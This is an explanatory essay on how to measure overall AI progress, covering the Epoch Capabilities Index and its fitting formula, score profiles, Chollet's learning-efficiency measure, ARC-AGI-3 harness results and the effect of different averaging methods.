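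To compare learning methods, researchers would train perhaps twenty of them on each task with the same compute budget. If the methods that learn Go best also tend to learn image classification and grasping best, better methods help across tasks. If each task favours a different method, the results would support the separate-problems view. Repeating the experiment with larger budgets would also show how much each task gains from compute. The experiment would be expensive, and researchers would have to decide how much tuning to allow for each task, because unlimited tuning would hide the difference they were looking for.

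A table with a row for each year comes closest to testing the shared-progress view's claim about cause, but it has the same weakness as the invented example because almost every column rises. Researchers would have to compare yearly changes instead of yearly scores and record the compute and effort behind each result. Twenty years of scores give only 19 changes, so the changes in two tasks would need a correlation of about 0.46 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Chess has a long enough record for this comparison, but dexterous manipulation does not.

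## How to measure overall AI progress

Nobody has yet compiled scores for chess, Go, image classification and manipulation in one table, so people tracking overall AI progress rely on measures built mostly for language models. Some of these measures give each system a single number, while others give it a profile of separate scores.

A single number loses little if AI progress is shared across tasks, but a separate score for each task is better if the tasks are separate problems. Even when tasks improve from a common cause, they can do so at very different speeds, and a single number then hides the slow ones. The general factor among language models can justify using one number for them, but not for a chess engine or a robot policy.

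### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks wear out quickly. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts their useful life at one to three years, after which the best models score close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no informative test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

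score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores.

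This links models that were never given the same test. In a made-up example with α fixed at 1, an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a middle model scores 73%. The middle model is therefore 1 unit above the old one, since σ(1) is about 0.73. The middle model scores 27% on a hard test, so that test is 1 unit above the middle model. A new model scores 50% on the hard test, so it is level with that test and 2 units above the old model.

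The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the index's steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Epoch AI describes a version that combines 41 benchmarks. The published scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. For example, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting is at about 142 on the index, and it scored 78% on a set of maths contest problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

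Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record of 174 on its release in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier had risen by 0.55 of their original units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Based on their values for GPT-5 (2.65) and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81 and 1.97), one unit is worth about 24 to 29 points on the published scale, so the rate is roughly 13 to 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth became about 90% faster in April 2024. The same page gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, which puts the gain over the year to November 2025 at about 20 points. That probably overstates the underlying rate, because Bogaart and colleagues place Gemini 3 Pro above the trend.

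Small differences in the index don't mean much. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts Astra at 166, not 169, and Epoch AI warns that old scores can shift as new results come in. In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as a better-justified way to estimate uncertainty. The new method gives Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

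Tim H (2026) raises a problem with perfect scores in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The problem probably arises because no finite capability produces a score of exactly 100% under the formula, so a lower score has to stand in for it. With α = 1, replacing 100% with 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark, while replacing it with 99.9% puts the model 6.9 units above.

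### What a single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, but to test whether the simplest version of the method would be useful, they assumed that one could. For language models, it mostly is useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predicted scores match the real ones with an average R² of 0.81.

The prediction errors follow a pattern. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension that he named "Claudiness", meaning strong coding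 with poor vision and maths.

These are differences among systems that can all attempt most of the tests. The method cannot rank Stockfish against EVA-02, because they have no test in common. Suppose a table contains only chess engines with chess scores and image classifiers with image scores. The predicted scores depend only on the difference C − D, so adding 10 to the capability of every chess engine and to the difficulty of every chess test changes none of them. The data therefore fit equally well whether Stockfish is placed above or below EVA-02. Software would still give each system a capability number, but arbitrary settings would determine which was higher.

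A general model that attempts both tasks would connect the two groups, but with absurd results. Suppose α is again 1, the general model scores 2% on a chess test and 80% on an image test, and Stockfish scores 98% on the chess test. The formula then rates Stockfish 7.8 units more capable than the general model and predicts that it would classify 99.99% of the pictures correctly, although Stockfish can't classify pictures at all. Epoch AI excludes such cases by requiring results on at least four benchmarks, and cautions that highly specialised models may receive low scores even if they are very capable in their own field. It also leaves out benchmarks with Elo-style ratings, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. A chess test could still qualify if it reported the share of points won against a fixed opponent.

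Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that such extrapolations greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than most work. If Naam is right, replacing the index with a profile built from the same benchmarks wouldn't help.

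### Profiles of separate scores

Eckersley and Nasser's 2017 catalogue is an early profile of the whole field. It divided AI into problems, gave each problem one or more metrics, and recorded programs' scores on each. It also marked how hard problems were for people, from those that most capable people can solve to those that even human organisations cannot. Its main headings covered games, vision, written and spoken language, music and safety, but not robotics, so anyone using it to judge overall AI progress would have missed the field that was furthest behind. A practical weakness of profiles is that somebody has to keep every line up to date, and this project stopped after 2017.

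*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead bases its measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an influential psychological account of human mental abilities. It scores ten abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, and each counts for a tenth of the total. A model that remembers nothing from one session to the next therefore loses points however good its mathematics is, whereas an average of popular benchmarks could hide that gap. But the measure deliberately excludes movement and touch, so it does not cover dexterous manipulation either.

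In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales, according to how much it demands of different kinds of ability and knowledge. A model's ability on one scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The ECI compares C with D in a similar way, but on a single scale. Unlike a list of benchmark scores, the 18 scales can suggest why a model fails. In principle, a chess problem and a grasping task could both be rated on such scales, but only if people could agree on how much spatial reasoning, for example, each requires.

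Epoch's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are a more modest version of the idea. Lee reports that Astra, at 166, led Claude Fable 5.1, at 164, on the general index. Astra also had a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A software company choosing by the general index would have picked the model with the lower software score, though the three-point gap is small. Epoch adjusts each of these indices to the level of the general one, so they are better for comparing models within a field than for judging which field is progressing faster.

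A profile's value depends on how much it improves prediction. In Zhu's tests on language models, it helped a little, and only with some prediction methods. It would probably help a great deal across the four tasks, since a system can excel at one and be incapable of another. Stockfish, for example, plays superb chess but cannot classify images.

### Measuring how quickly a system learns

An index and a profile both record how well a system performs, but not how much built-in knowledge or training it needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill alone is therefore the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge, which he calls priors, or by adding training data. In chess, Deep Blue relied largely on what its developers engineered into it, while AlphaZero learned from games against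 itself.

Eckersley and Nasser reported that programs had solved bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple reading question, when they could train on 10,000 examples of each kind, but not when they had only 1,000. The best score on bAbI in 2017 therefore depended as much on the amount of training data allowed as on the program. Partly for this reason, they recommended specifying the training data as well as the task for each metric.

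Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

learning efficiency = average over tasks of [skill × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)]

Generalising is hard when the test situations differ a lot from those in training. If two programs reach the same strength at a new game with priors worth 10 units each, but one needs 90 units of experience and the other 990, the first is ten times as efficient because it uses 100 units in total rather than 1,000. These units are invented, and in practice nobody knows how to measure a pretrained network's knowledge and a programmer's design choices on one scale.

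A program may play chess well without having abilities that are useful for many other tasks. Its skill still seems to indicate intelligence because people judge machines as they judge each other, and a person who plays chess well must have learned it with such abilities. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless that task is to learn a broad range of new ones.

Some people see this as moving the goalposts. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who complained that whenever a computer managed something like good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. He answers that the intelligence belonged to the researchers who wrote the program. This is convincing for Deep Blue but less so for AlphaZero, where the researchers supplied a learning method and the program learned the strategy. He also accepts that skill is a good measure when people only want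 the task done. For example, someone who needs a robot to fold towels cares how many demonstrations it took only because of the cost.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measured

Chollet built a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on these principles. Its puzzles assume only basic knowledge close to what people are born with, and each has its own rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments. People can solve all of them, but the best general model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July.

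In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two results for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the task to a model and carries out its actions. The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Converted to odds, the second score is about 600 times the first. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models.

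Chollet's argument explains why the gap matters. If people improve the harness, the software around a model, they add something like a prior, even though the model's parameters stay the same. A score of 99.9% may then reflect the harness as much as how well Astra learns. It is also reasonable to argue that a person who takes notes during a puzzle isn't cheating, and that if the same memory features help with many tasks, they are a shared method and belong in the measurement. One way to decide would be to freeze the harness and run it on unfamiliar tasks of quite different kinds.

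The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months also has two possible explanations. Models may have become much better at learning new tasks, or developers may have trained them on many similar environments. Keeping the test environments secret prevents models from memorising them but not from practising on similar ones, so developers can probably buy some skill at ARC too. Progress may look different on other tests of learning. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game with experience, and reported that they struggled to do so.

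Learning efficiency is worth reporting alongside skill, but it can't replace it. A defender of the shared-progress view could argue that if computing power keeps getting cheaper, a method that turns huge amounts of experience into skill is valuable even if it learns slowly. This is right for Go, but for robot hands, where examples are scarce, learning from few of them may matter most.

### How the choice of average picks the winner

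Anyone who combines scores from different tasks also has to choose weights. Suppose two invented systems have these results, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Chess | Go | Image classification | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| System B | 60 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

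A: (100 × 100 × 90 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 55

B: (60 × 50 × 90 × 60)^(1/4) ≈ 63

| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 55 | 63 |
| Arithmetic mean, with manipulation entered as two tests with equal scores | 62 | 64 |
| Arithmetic mean without manipulation | 97 | 67 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 50 |

With the arithmetic mean, ten extra points in chess make up for ten lost in manipulation. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so a very low score pulls it down and a zero makes it zero. This also makes it sensitive to small changes in low scores. If A improved from 10 to 20 in manipulation, its geometric mean would rise to 65, overtaking B's.

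Ho and colleagues acknowledge that, in their method, splitting a benchmark into two similar ones gives it roughly double weight. The third row of the table shows the same effect. B has the higher arithmetic mean when manipulation counts for more than 37.5% of the total, and here it counts for 40% because two of the five tests measure manipulation. A research community could change the result unintentionally by publishing more manipulation benchmarks than chess benchmarks.

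The right mean depends on what the systems are for. If a job requires a robot to recognise an object and then pick it up, and the scores are independent success rates, A succeeds in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of attempts and B in 54%. For someone who wants a chess opponent, only the first column matters. Neither mean solves the problem of comparing units across tasks.

### What a progress report should state

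System A averages 75 whether it is one trained network or four specialist programs with a switch that selects one for each task. A report should therefore include how many separately trained systems produced the scores and whether any of them shared training.

It should also include how much work went into each task, such as choosing hyperparameters, recording human demonstrations and changing the harness. That work affects how to interpret a recent robotics claim. Anthropic, quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models did, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. The company also says the model outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot. This would be important evidence for a shared system if independent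 testers confirmed it with little tuning, but if the result depended on months of work on the control software, it would be closer to Robocurve's bottles.

Every score should be reported with the compute used to train and run the system. If each doubling of compute added five points to the average, four times the compute would be enough to produce A's ten-point lead in the arithmetic mean. The compute figures let readers tell whether a higher score comes from a better method or from more compute.

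Finally, a report should list the tasks it left out and explain why. Leaving out manipulation triples A's lead, from 10 points to 30. Manipulation is easy to leave out because tests with real robot hands are slower and more expensive than tests of games and image classification, which run on a computer.
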